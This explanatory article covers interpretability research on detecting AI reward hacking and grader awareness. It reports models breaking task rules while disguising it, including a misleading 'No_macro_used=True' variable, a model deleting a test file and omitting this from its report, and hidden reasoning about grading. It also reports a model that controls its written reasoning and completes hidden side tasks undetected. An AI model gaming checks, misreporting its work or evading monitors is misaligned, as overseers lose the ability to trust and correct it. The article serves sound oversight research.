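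Anthropic used this method on Mythos Preview during a task the model had to complete without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about a grader, but the descriptions of its activations at that variable included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection".

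The interpretation is plausible, but a person reading the script would probably suspect the same thing. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may have inferred the motive from an activation that represented only the false label. A useful control would be a script that has the same variable but really doesn't use macros. If the descriptions still mentioned cheating, they would reflect the odd variable name rather than a plan to deceive.

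In another case, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. Descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, and Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. The instructions mentioned a reward, so some of the descriptions may have reflected the prompt. The team didn't test whether thoughts of a grader affected what the model did in either case.

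### Checking the descriptions

Descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, where the truth is known. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. False claims did not become rarer with training. These checks don't directly test claims about a model's motives.

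The two copies could also have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The team ran a causal test by editing descriptions. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one activation in the prompt. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when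 the team added a random vector.

This suggests that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports a test on a small model trained to exploit known flaws in reward models while hiding this motive. An AI investigator identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with access to the descriptions, and in under 3% without them. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, independent work on a similar method, found that that method's descriptions were often plausible but lost much of the information, and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

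A fixed direction and a written description therefore suit different tasks. A direction gives one number that researchers can compare across millions of tokens and test with an AUROC. A description can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but its wording varies and someone has to interpret it. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of an 80,000-token rollout would also take about 40 million tokens. Researchers could use descriptions of a few suspicious passages to form a hypothesis, then build a probe to test it on many rollouts.

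### Thinking about the grader

Later system cards cover in more detail whether a model is thinking about how it will be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, reports that the model often reasons about being graded and does not always say so. This reasoning became more common during training, varied between coding environments and was less common in deployment. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

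Digital Applied (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that in the coding environments most open to exploitation, about 24% of training episodes involved hidden awareness of grading and 6% were actively exploitative. According to the commentary, the effect was on how the model presented its work, not on the code itself. If both figures are shares of all these episodes, at most a quarter of those flagged by an alarm for grader awareness would be exploitative, so Meinke's distinction between seeking reward and hacking it matters in practice.

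Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If written reasoning becomes less informative, reading activations could help, but only if the probes still work on cheats that the text does not reveal.

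### What outsiders can check

Names such as "guilt and shame" are interpretations, which researchers usually choose by looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the words it makes more likely. The feature may also respond to something else those texts share. Anthropic had to discard transcripts in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about a concept, which shows that the features often respond to a topic and not only to the model's own conduct.

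People outside the company can't repeat the measurements on Claude because they don't have its weights, but they can test the methods on other models. *Gemotions*, for example, applied the emotion method to Google's open Gemma 4 31B, using 171,000 stories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their method for several open models. Success on these models would support the methods, but it would not confirm what any particular Claude feature represents.

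Anthropic also describes the flagged episodes it published as a few examples out of many, and striking ones are more likely to appear in a report. If a "strategic manipulation" feature is active in a cheating episode, we need to know how often it is active when the model does similar work honestly. Anthropic could answer this without releasing the model by publishing, for each feature, the number of flags, the share that were right, and the AUROC on cheating and honest rollouts of the same tasks.
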